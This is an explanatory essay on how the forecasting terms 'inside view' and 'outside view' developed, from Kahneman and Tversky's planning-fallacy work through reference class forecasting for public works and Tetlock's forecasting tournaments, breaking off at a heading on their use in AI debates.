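# How the meaning of "inside view" changed, from research on the planning fallacy to debates about AI alignment

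## How the distinction was first drawn, 1977 to 1993

In research on forecasting, an inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the progress so far. An outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. A builder takes the inside view of a renovation if he adds up the days on his schedule, and the outside view if he looks up how long his last twenty renovations took. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the contrast in *Intuitive Prediction*, under slightly different names. They used it to explain why people who plan projects keep underestimating the time and money they will need, an error that often came from taking the inside view.

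Some AI researchers now use the term to mean nearly the reverse. Their inside view on, say, when AI will match human experts is the opinion they have worked out for themselves and would defend at length. Reference pages on two online forums where people discuss AI risk describe looser usage. According to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, people sometimes apply the two terms to other contrasts, and according to LessWrong's *inside outside view*, the possible meaning of "outside view" has expanded. Whether the old warning applies to the new usage depends on what the warning was about and how much evidence supported it.

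### Two kinds of information

Kahneman and Tversky wrote their 1977 report for the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They had in mind a dialogue between an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who knows the mistakes that experts tend to make. They regarded these mistakes as systematic and compared them to visual illusions. A forecaster who knows about a bias still finds the biased answer compelling, just as a person who knows that two lines are equally long still sees one as longer. Experts therefore needed a procedure, because telling them to be careful would do little to prevent the mistakes.

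The procedure depends on distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Singular information, or case data, describes the particular case. Distributional information, or base-rate data, describes how outcomes were distributed in similar cases. In predicting a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. In predicting a patient's life expectancy, age, health and medical history are singular, and population statistics are distributional.

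Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base-rate data from what Bayesian statisticians call a prior, which is the set of probabilities a person holds before new evidence arrives. Data count as base-rate data because of their content, even if the forecaster learns them last. The original distinction was therefore between kinds of evidence, which matters for the later history of the terms. It did not depend on who held a belief, when they came to hold it, or how confident they were.

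Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect the distribution even when they know it. Their main example was planning. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, and a study of engineers had found a similar bias in their estimates of repair times at power stations. Kahneman and Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy. They allowed that wishful thinking explains some of it, but it often appears even where people are penalized for underestimating. They therefore attributed it to the way planners think, which they called an "internal approach" because the planner focuses on the components of the specific problem and neglects the outcomes of similar ones.

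Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a building to explain why attention to the components makes a forecast too optimistic. The building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike, the weather holds, and so on through a long list. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may still be large. Suppose there are ten possible disturbances, each with a 5% chance of happening and none affecting the others. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of delay is about 40%. With twenty such disturbances, the chance of delay is about 64%. A planner who correctly judges that each item will probably be fine can easily conclude that the whole project will probably be fine. Many planners do add a margin for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely large enough, because planners anchor on their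 original estimate and adjust it too little.

The alternative was an "external approach", which treats the problem as one of many. The forecaster asks how long similar projects usually take, without trying to work out how this one might fail. Past completion times already include the effects of strikes, storms and other events that nobody thought to list. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking the external question in addition to the internal one. They said that base rates do not guarantee an accurate forecast but give some protection against wholly unrealistic ones.

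They also observed that anything that makes a problem look unique encourages the internal approach, including close acquaintance with the case and deep involvement in it. The wording of the question matters too. Someone asked what a new product will cost to develop will probably break the cost into parts and add them up. Someone asked for the same information as a percentage over budget is more likely to remember other products and their overruns. Changing the unit can therefore give the forecaster many comparable projects where there seemed to be none.

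### The five-step correction

Besides the planning fallacy, the report describes a second error, which the correction formula addresses directly. Suppose an editor finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of comparable, recently published books. He will probably predict that its sales will also be in the top 5%. Kahneman and Tversky called this matching, because the forecaster picks an outcome as extreme as his impression. Matching would be sound if impressions predicted sales perfectly, but they don't. The less accurately they predict sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average for books of that type. If the editor's impressions had no relation to sales, his best forecast would be the same for every book of that type.

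The procedure takes the expert through five steps.

The expert first chooses a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes he knows or can estimate. Several classes usually fit. A new book belongs with the author's other books, with books on its topic, and with hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives a firmer estimate of the distribution of outcomes but may mix books that have little in common. A narrow class, such as the author's other books, gives a natural comparison, but the new book may fall outside the range of what the author has achieved before. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise in this example, but they gave no general rule for choosing a class.

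The second step is to estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class, or at least its average and some measure of its spread. The expert can use sales statistics where they exist, and otherwise makes his own estimate.

Third, the expert uses everything he knows about the case to make an intuitive estimate. The singular information enters at this step, and the analyst does not try to limit its influence.

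In the fourth step the expert judges predictability, written ρ (rho), which is the correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes. It runs from 0 for forecasts that carry no information to 1 for perfect ones. If there are no records of past forecasts to calculate it from, the expert can place his task on a scale between things that people predict well, such as tomorrow's temperature, and things they predict badly, such as stock prices. Or he can estimate how often he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell more. If that proportion is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of ρ. An editor who orders 80% of pairs correctly has a ρ of about 0.6, while one who orders 60% correctly has a ρ of only about 0.2. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts tend to overrate their ability to predict, because outcomes look more predictable in hindsight than they were and because people remember the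 times when a strong first impression proved right.

The fifth step puts the pieces together:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In the report's example, books in the category sell 4,000 copies on average, the expert's intuitive estimate is 12,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If ρ were 0.2, the corrected estimate would be 5,600.

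The formula follows from the ordinary theory of linear prediction. Suppose a manuscript impressed the editor by z standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) more than the average manuscript does. If the editor forecasts by matching, he will predict sales z standard deviations above average. The best straight-line prediction is ρ × z standard deviations above average, so the sound forecast lies a fraction ρ of the way from the class average to the intuitive forecast. The derivation assumes that the expert did match. If he had already moderated his forecast, the formula would moderate it a second time. To check whether he matched, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the analyst ask what share of manuscripts would have made a stronger impression and what share of books sold more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about equal, the expert was matching.

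The formula gives considerable weight to the expert's knowledge of the case. In the worked example, the result, 8,800, is closer to the intuition than to the base rate. The expert may also keep his first estimate after seeing the corrected one. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information, and that the problem was how to remove the bias from them, not whether to accept or reject them. This may surprise readers who know the inside view only as a mistake to avoid. In 1977 the mistake was using case data without regard to their predictive value, which the formula accounted for through ρ.

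### What the 1977 report left open

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had tried their methods only enough to believe them feasible, and that nobody had evaluated them systematically. They offered the methods as suggestions for better practice. The biases had experimental support, while the case for the corrective methods rested on a statistical rationale and a worked example.

Kahneman and Tversky also raised an objection that an expert might make: a procedure that pulls every forecast toward the average will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond anything in the record. They agreed, but answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly declaring many others exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, whose errors add up across the list, but a weaker one for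 someone facing a single decision on which an extreme outcome would have very large effects. The second half of the report is more relevant to that person. It covers ranges of outcomes because, as Kahneman and Tversky noted, the possibility of an extreme result may matter more to a decision than the best single estimate.

They found that people make such ranges far too narrow. When people give ranges that they think have a 98% chance of containing the true value, about 2% of the true values should fall outside. Across many studies, more than 25% typically did. The remedy again starts from the reference class. If a range of width c covers a given share of outcomes in the class, then under standard assumptions the range for the individual case has width c × √(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.4, the range shrinks by only 8%. Even the editor with a ρ of 0.6 should give a range 80% as wide as the one for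 books in general. Knowledge of the case can change a best guess a lot while barely reducing the uncertainty around it, which many of their students found hard to believe.

The third limit has the most bearing on later arguments about AI. Kahneman and Tversky called some problems "essentially unique", meaning that little or no relevant distributional information exists for them. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. In such cases the expert has to rely only on singular information. A forecast of when a field of research will reach a goal that no field has reached before looks much like the second example. The founding text of the outside view therefore seems to exempt the kind of question on which AI researchers now take an inside view.

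The exemption for "essentially unique" problems is narrower than it looks, partly because the same report shows how to find a class even without directly relevant data. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that long-term forecasts always lack such data, because the relevant distribution lies in the future. Their example was England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport systems in the year 2000. The forecaster could estimate the distribution of England's present shares across many advanced technologies, adjust it for the long-term trend in England's trading position, and then ask how transport systems would compare with the rest. They did not explain why this method works for transport systems but not for the leukaemia cure. Deciding which problems are "essentially unique" was a matter of judgment in 1977 and still is.

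The other reason is overconfidence. Weather forecasters, who see the same patterns recur and learn the outcome the next day, gave temperature ranges that were almost exactly right. Few other experts have that advantage, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "overconfidence prevails" where base rates are missing and only singular information remains. A small demonstration showed that the problem worsens when people know less. Asked for the air distance between London and Tel Aviv, people gave ranges that were meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true figure but missed it 15% of the time. For New Delhi and Peking, which are nearly the same distance apart but were less familiar to them, they gave wider ranges and still missed 28% of the time. So an expert on a unique problem must use case data, but has particular reason to distrust the precision of the result.

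### Four ways of judging uncertainty

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" appear in Kahneman and Tversky's 1981 report *Variants of Uncertainty*, which they published as a paper in 1982. Its subject was broader than forecasting. Statisticians treat uncertainty as a single quantity, probability, whereas people seem to experience several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

Kahneman and Tversky first asked where a person locates the uncertainty. It may seem to lie in the world, as with a coin about to be tossed or a volcano that may erupt, or in the person's own ignorance, as with someone who thinks, but is not certain, that Mont Blanc is the tallest mountain in Europe. The difference shows in English usage. People talk about "the probability" of a change of regime in a country next year, but it sounds odd to talk about "the probability" that some river is larger than the Nile, since the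 answer is already on record. Within each type, Kahneman and Tversky then distinguished two modes of judgment, according to the evidence the person consults.

| Mode | Where the uncertainty seems to lie | What the person consults | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | In the world | How often the outcome occurred in similar cases | John is probably at home this morning, because he usually is when people call |
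| Singular | In the world | The tendencies of this particular case | John is probably at home, because he likes to work there |
| Reasoned | In the person's own ignorance | Evidence and arguments | New York is probably north of Rome, because it is colder |
| Introspective | In the person's own ignorance | A feeling that the answer is right | Her name is probably Doris |

(New York is in fact south of Rome, as they pointed out.)

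Kahneman and Tversky applied the new terms to the two modes of judging uncertainty in the world. In the singular mode, people take an "inside view" of the causal system that most immediately produces the outcome. In the distributional mode, they take an "outside view", which treats the case as one drawn from a larger set. Kahneman and Tversky conjectured that people generally prefer the singular mode and that the distributional mode is more likely to give accurate estimates. They suspected that the second claim was quite general, based on a planning story that Kahneman returned to in 1993.

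To a large extent, this scheme already separated things that people later conflated under the name "inside view". A conclusion that someone derives from general arguments resembles the reasoned mode. A hunch that someone cannot justify resembles the introspective mode, where confidence rests on what Kahneman and Tversky called "an unanalyzed experience". In 1981 they called neither of these an inside view and applied that name only to judgments about what a particular causal system would do. Their phrase "causal system" gives some basis for the later use of the term to mean a causal model, an account of how the parts of a system act on one another. Still, the person in their example who judges that John is at home because he likes to work there has only an impression of John's tendencies, not a worked-out model of him.

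The match is imperfect in other ways too. Kahneman and Tversky's examples of reasoned and introspective judgment concern settled facts, such as latitudes and names, whereas a chain of argument about the future of a technology combines uncertainty in the world with ignorance about the arguments. They expected many such mixed cases and did not intend the four modes as a complete classification. The scheme also doesn't distinguish judgments a person reached alone from those taken over from others, as one later sense of "inside view" does. An expert who gives the base rate from his own research and a student who repeats it on trust are both in the distributional mode.

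The paper also describes a difficulty with probabilities estimated from the inside. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to one. This rule seems self-evident to someone who counts past April days with and without rain. But Kahneman and Tversky observed that it is much less compelling to someone who weighs tendencies or arguments, because he may find strong support for both of two opposed hypotheses, or hardly any for either.

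### The curriculum team

Most later writers cite the version of the distinction in Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a *Management Science* article about how managers deal with risk. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique, and that this produces two opposite faults. Managers are too cautious about individual gambles, because they do not consider how risks even out over many of them. They are also too optimistic in their forecasts, because they take an inside view, which bases the forecast on plans and scenarios.

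They illustrated the inside view with an experience of Kahneman's. In 1976 he belonged to a team that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. After about a year, with some good work done, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member of the team who was an expert in curriculum development how long other teams that had started from nothing had needed from a comparable stage. The expert replied that about 40% had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked whether this team had any advantage over the others, he said that if anything it was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team put his figures aside, carried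 on, and finished the project about eight years later.

The expert's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the record of the other teams but had not connected it with his own team. Kahneman and Tversky had described this neglect of distributional information in 1977, and it occurred here even though the group was writing a textbook on the subject.

The story has obvious weaknesses as evidence, including that its figures changed between published versions. When Kahneman and Tversky told it in 1981, the estimates ran from 18 months to three years, most of the comparable teams had failed, and the successful ones had taken five to nine years, with a median of seven. In the version published twelve years later, about 40% had failed and the range was seven to ten years. Both versions rely on memories of figures that were themselves recalled from memory, so the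 40% is not a measurement. The lesson still holds, because in both versions even the most pessimistic member of the team expected to finish years sooner than the fastest comparable team had.

Kahneman and Lovallo drew their definitions from this story, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson reproduced in a 2007 blog post, *Beware the Inside View*. A forecaster who takes the inside view concentrates on the case at hand, considering the plan and the obstacles to completing it, constructing scenarios of future progress, and extrapolating current trends. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at the statistics of a class of similar cases, then compares the present case with the others to judge where in the distribution it belongs. He essentially ignores the details of the case and does not try to forecast the course of the project, though the comparison lets some case data back in,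 as when the expert rated the team slightly below average. The emphasis had shifted from the 1977 report's formula for blending two kinds of evidence to a choice between two competing modes of forecasting.

Kahneman and Lovallo counted the extrapolation of current trends as part of the inside view, though readers who know the later debates may associate it with the outside view. They were thinking of the project's own trend, as when a team that has written two chapters in a year uses that pace to estimate how long the remaining chapters will take. In the 1977 report's example of England's market share, a trend helped to estimate the distribution for the whole reference class. Together, the two texts suggest that a trend belongs to the inside view when it is the record of the case itself, and to the outside view when it describes the class with which the forecaster compares the case.

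### How strong was the claim for the outside view?

Kahneman and Lovallo's main claim was that if people apply both methods "with equal intelligence and skill", it should be obvious that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers singled out this claim in a 2002 review. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, copied that review to a mailing list with a question about forecasts of technology.

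As the word "obvious" suggests, the claim rests on an argument, essentially the one about the building. The scenario that a planner finds most likely may still be improbable, because it is one of a great many, and outcomes he cannot imagine a scenario for can still happen. The claim applies only when both forecasts are made with equal skill, so it does not imply that a careless comparison with a badly chosen class will beat a careful study of the case. Kahneman and Lovallo also repeated the concession of 1977 that the outside view is conservative, does well with common events, and will fail to predict extreme and exceptional ones.

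Kahneman and Lovallo regarded their main point as a psychological one, that people overwhelmingly prefer the inside view. People can even treat this preference as a moral matter. Physicians and lawyers, for example, often object to statistical reasoning about individual cases, because trying seriously to understand the particular case seems more responsible to them than comparing it crudely with others that look similar. This may help explain how "inside view" could later become a term of praise, since the people Kahneman and Lovallo were criticising already considered it the conscientious way to form a judgment.

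Kahneman and Lovallo looked for confirmation in calibration studies, which test whether people are right as often as they expect to be. Respondents who said they were "99% sure" of an answer were typically correct about 80% of the time. Yet when researchers asked them after the session how many questions they had got right, the overconfidence disappeared. Kahneman and Lovallo interpreted the confidence in each answer as an inside view and the estimate of the total as an outside view, which was more accurate even though the respondents' knowledge was the same.

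This striking result concerns confidence in answers to questions, not a project forecast like the curriculum team's. A respondent who is 99% sure of an answer has no plan, no obstacles and no scenario of future progress. Under the 1981 classification, his uncertainty comes from ignorance, and he judges it in the reasoned or the introspective mode, neither of which then counted as an inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo had therefore extended the term by 1993, from forecasts about a particular project to confidence in a particular belief. The extension is defensible, since in both cases people neglect a relevant frequency. But managers took from the paper a claim about the accuracy of project forecasts, although its experimental evidence was about confidence in answers.

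The curriculum team took eight years, which was within the expert's range of seven to ten. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, a book excerpt in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman later called the accuracy of that forecast "surely a fluke" and said it was not evidence that the outside view is valid. He added that the expert's survey of other teams was informal and fell short of scientific standards.

He defended a general argument that partly resembles the 1977 formula. The base rate supplies a baseline prediction, the one to make about a case when nothing is known except its category. Details of the case then justify adjustments. If all one knows about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess at her height is the average for women there, but one should guess higher after learning that her son is the starting centre of his high-school basketball team. In a 2003 article quoted in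 the online chapter *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman had similarly advised managers to find the reference class, establish its distribution, and then place the project within it.

Kahneman also explained why the team's extrapolation had failed. The members had projected forward from the chapters they had already written, but those chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team was probably most committed when it wrote them. Divorces, illnesses and difficulties with the bureaucracy followed, none of which anyone could have put in a plan. Other teams' completion times already included the delays caused by their own troubles. He concluded that the outside view, if the reference class is properly chosen, will show roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside estimate is not even close. Neither the anecdote nor the quiz results could show how often it does so for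 real projects, and experimenters did not begin to collect predictions and completion dates until 1994.

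## What experiments and forecasting tournaments tested, 1994 to 2015

Kahneman and Lovallo claimed that the outside view gives more realistic forecasts. This could mean that forecasts stop erring in one direction, or that each forecast comes closer to the truth. If one student finishes an essay ten days later than she predicted and another finishes ten days earlier, their forecasts have no bias on average, but each is off by ten days. Experimenters found fairly good evidence that paying attention to past cases can reduce bias, but much less evidence that it makes individual forecasts more accurate.

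### Students and their deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reported five studies. In the first, 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. They also gave a best-case date, assuming the work went perfectly, and a worst-case date, assuming it went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, students predicted that they would need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. The averages understate the delays because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

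Although the predicted dates were inaccurate, they were still a good guide to the order in which students would finish. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Adding three weeks to every prediction would have removed the average error without changing the predicted order.

In the second study, 104 students each named a school task and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The school tasks took 10.7 days on average, but students had predicted 5.8. The other tasks took 9.2 days instead of the predicted 5.0. Students were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates for school tasks, but met only 37% of them. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the predictions would be checked against the outcomes. Those students were just as optimistic, so the others were probably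 not giving early dates merely to make a good impression.

These results show that people were optimistic, but not that the inside view was the cause. In the third study, 78 students therefore thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience. This is direct evidence that people neglect similar cases when they plan. But the students also hardly considered obstacles, which Kahneman and Lovallo include in their definition of the inside view. We can therefore learn little from these results about forecasters who carefully study what could go wrong.

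The fourth study tested a remedy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group predicted their finishing time without prompting. A second group first recalled how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen. In a fifth study, other students predicted when members of the unprompted group would finish.

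| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who connected past assignments to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers predicting for the students with no prompt | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling the past made no detectable difference by itself. When people also connected it to the present task, their predictions were no longer too early on average, and 60% of them finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29% of the unprompted group. But the predictions of those who made the connection were no closer to the actual times. Some were now too late, and these balanced the ones that were still too early.

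It is also unclear whether the outside view removed the bias. Students said they usually finished about one day before a deadline, but they finished this assignment roughly three to five days early. If they had relied on their memories, their predictions would have been far too pessimistic. Their actual predictions had no significant correlation with the past times they reported. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that writing a more pessimistic scenario might have produced the whole effect. Imagining how this particular assignment could drag on is arguably a better inside view rather than an outside view.

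The observers did use the record. Nearly half of them mentioned the other student's past experience, while 2% of the students doing the task mentioned their own. But the observers were no more accurate, because they were too pessimistic by 1.7 days and the students were too optimistic by 1.3. Observers who saw only the other student's plans still predicted 8.0 days, so most of the observers' caution did not come from the record. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have compelling evidence that recalling past performance can improve people's estimates of their own completion times.

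A more formal exercise had similar results many years later. In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) had people list similar projects and recall when they had finished each one, usually relative to their original prediction. Some participants also received the average and were told to use it. The exercise made predictions less optimistic in three of four studies, which had 1,425 participants in total. In one of those three, however, people recalled that they had usually finished earlier than predicted, which gave them a reason to choose an earlier date, but they chose a later one. Friesdorf suggested that people may have made a blunt adjustment instead of basing their forecasts on their records.

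### Asking about many projects at once

If optimism comes from treating a project as a single case, asking people about a whole set of projects should reduce it. Kahneman and Lovallo had used this idea to interpret the quiz results, in which people were overconfident about each answer but not about their total score.

In *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, Griffin and Buehler (1999) compared how likely students thought a prediction about one of their real projects was to come true with how often they expected such predictions to come true across a set. When different students answered the two kinds of question, both kinds of answer were too optimistic and neither predicted the outcomes well. When the same students answered both, their estimates for the set were more cautious than those for single projects, but still too optimistic.

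Griffin and Buehler's result counts against the simpler explanation that people become realistic as soon as they stop thinking about one case at a time. It does not refute Kahneman and Tversky's advice to consult distributional data, because a question about a set of projects does not tell anyone how similar projects turned out. A student can answer it by imagining each plan going well and counting the successes. Griffin and Buehler also found that frequency judgments were no more accurate than single-case judgments for general-knowledge questions, which weakens the quiz evidence.

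### Reference class forecasting for public works

*Delusions of Success*, Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, brought the outside view to a wider audience of managers. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts one of their examples. Students entering a college expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, who were first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20% lower on average. The researchers could recognise the optimism without seeing any grades, because the average student cannot outperform 84% of students. The example is again evidence of reduced bias, but because it includes no grades, it does not show whether any individual student made a better forecast.

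Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the managers' advice into a procedure for setting budgets, called reference class forecasting. He and his colleagues had found that, after allowing for inflation, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct for optimism using data from past projects, and the Department for Transport commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out how.

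The forecaster starts by choosing a class of completed projects that is large enough for reliable statistics but similar enough to the new project. For transport, Flyvbjerg and Cowi put roads in one class, rail in another, and bridges and tunnels in a third, because statistical tests suggested that the risk of overruns was similar within each.

The next step is to find how cost overruns are distributed in the class. Among 172 completed road projects, 40% went over budget by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.

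The forecaster then decides how much risk of an overrun to accept and reads the increase, or uplift, from the distribution. If planners of a motorway estimate its cost at £100 million and will accept a 20% chance of exceeding the budget, they add 32% and ask for £132 million. For a 50% chance they add 15%, and for a 10% chance they add 45%. A 50% chance may suit a government funding many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but a city with one project and no other source of money needs a lower risk of overrun.

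The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in an October 2004 review of plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. Based on cost overruns in earlier rail projects, they needed to add 40%, for a budget of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57%, for a budget of £400 million, to have an 80% chance. By this estimate, the promoters' total of about £320 million was more likely than not to be too low. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which carried out the review, thought that even the higher budgets were probably too low, because the project was at an earlier stage than those the percentages were meant for.

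When planners apply Flyvbjerg's method, an inside view is still part of the forecast. The £255 million estimate for the tram line came from the details of that project, and the reference class supplied only a correction. Flyvbjerg's claim that the method bypasses human bias by going directly to outcomes is therefore only partly true of the way planners use it. The correction also differs somewhat from the 1977 formula, in which the weight of the expert's estimate depended on how well experts could predict. The uplift raises every estimate in the class by the same percentage, which removes an average bias but does not help planners tell which projects will overrun most.

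Flyvbjerg allowed planners to consider the details of a project when choosing the uplift, but they could use a lower one only if they had evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of earlier projects did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly requires an objective justification for reductions, and describes inside-view forecasts as subjective and therefore biased. This approach is harsher than Kahneman and Tversky's, which treated expert intuitions as containing useful information. The strictness makes sense in a budget process, where people who want a project approved could use any exception to justify optimistic forecasts. But the outside view also needs judgment, since someone must decide which past projects belong in the reference class.

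### Honest optimism or deliberate understatement

Planners might also understate costs on purpose. Cities compete for public money, and a city that estimates its costs honestly can lose funding to one that understates them. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation and reports that project managers have confirmed it is common.

Flyvbjerg rejected poor data and methods as an explanation for the overruns because such errors should fall about equally on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve, and the actual errors did neither. This pattern is good evidence of a bias, but it fits deliberate understatement just as well as honest optimism. He thought that both occur and that deliberate understatement matters more when political pressure is high. The British government's later report *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* also names both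 as possible causes, along with economic incentives to see projects go ahead.

The transport records show that official estimates were too low, but not how much of the error came from taking an inside view. If a city submits a figure that its own planners do not believe, the overrun is not evidence of how those planners think. The student experiments are better evidence of honest error because no funding depended on the answers, but they concerned essays and household tasks, not railways.

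An uplift can correct for either cause, provided that planners do not lower their estimates in response. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, warns that contractors who expect a 25% uplift could reduce their estimates by 20%. The uplift would then only restore the original estimate, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Flyvbjerg also acknowledged that people may spend a reserve because it is available. This makes the method hard to check. If a motorway with a budget of £132 million ends up costing £130 million, the forecast may have been accurate, or the builders may have spent money they could have saved. His 2006 article could not resolve this, because it described how he and his colleagues derived and first used the uplifts, but not how the projects turned out.

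Other researchers have questioned whether reference class forecasting works as promised. Themsen (2019) refers to "the inaccuracy of reference class forecasting" in the subtitle of *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*. Park, in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, asks whether a method developed to correct honest mistakes has succeeded in Britain's public sector, where political pressures also affect estimates. A convincing test would compare the final costs of new projects with forecasts made before construction, and separate forecasting errors from money spent because it was available.

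### Tetlock's advice and the forecasting tournaments

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recommend using both the outside view and the inside view. In one example, the task is to estimate how likely it is that a family called the Renzettis has a pet. Tetlock and Gardner recommend first finding out what share of American households own a pet, which they put at 62%, and then adjusting for what is known about the Renzettis. Many people would start with the details about the family instead.

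They start with the base rate because people tend to stay close to the first number they consider. A base rate is at least a meaningful place to start, whereas a number suggested by a vivid detail may not be. They then investigate the particular case by asking what would have to be true for the event to happen and looking for evidence of each condition. One of the book's rules is to find the right balance between the inside and outside views.

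The main difference from the 1977 procedure is the order. Kahneman and Tversky's expert made an intuitive estimate first and then moved it towards the class average, while Tetlock and Gardner's forecaster starts with the figure for the class and adjusts it for the evidence about the case. Tetlock and Gardner give no formula for the size of the adjustment, which depends on judgment and practice. Neither procedure treats the outside view as sufficient without evidence about the case.

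Some engineers are also trying to combine the inside and outside views. In *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, Sing, Kazeem and colleagues used 33 completed infrastructure projects in Hong Kong to study how reference class forecasting could be used with an analysis of project risks.

Much of the evidence behind *Superforecasting* came from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers competed in tournaments funded by a research agency of the US intelligence community. They gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organisers scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known.

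In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016) reported that less than an hour of training consistently improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years, compared with a control group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In its simplest form, a forecaster who always gives a 70% probability to what then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. A 10% improvement would lower the score to 0.081, the same as giving about 71.5% instead of 70%. The gain is small for any one forecast, but impressive for such short training that applied to a wide range of questions.

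The training included comparison classes, Tetlock's name for reference classes, but it also told forecasters to look for good information, update their forecasts, use statistical models and review their mistakes. Trainees also learned to consider who held power in a dispute and what those people wanted, which is information about the particular case. The gain of 6 to 11% is therefore the effect of the training as a whole, and Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts helped most to later research. Comparing people who chose to use comparison classes with people who did not would not isolate the effect either, because forecasters who look for a base rate may be more careful in other ways, and they may look for one mostly when a question has obvious precedents.

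The effect of using base rates is also hard to separate from other influences among the best performers, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. He reported that they habitually began with the outside view, but they also did well on tests of reasoning, updated often and worked in teams with other strong forecasters. Their success supports using base rates as part of forecasting, but it does not show that a base rate alone would have beaten the forecasts they made after studying the case.

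### Where these methods had something to work with

In all this research, forecasters had similar past cases to consult, or could have looked for them. The students had finished many assignments, the transport planners had records of completed roads and railways, and tournament forecasters could often find out how often comparable events had occurred. Researchers could also measure the errors by comparing the forecasts with recorded outcomes.

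Most of the tests also had short horizons. The students' tasks usually took days or weeks, and tournament questions generally had answers within a year. Large transport projects take much longer, but Flyvbjerg could draw on decades of completed ones. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions had declined towards chance by about five years ahead. He and Gardner knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead.

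According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), planners of fusion power plants have begun to use reference class forecasting even though there is no fleet of fusion plants to draw figures from. Programmes such as Britain's STEP instead assemble a reference class from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. They use the combined record to calculate an uplift for their estimates, but they cannot check whether it is right for fusion until some plants have been built.

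## How the terms entered arguments about AI, 2005 to 2010

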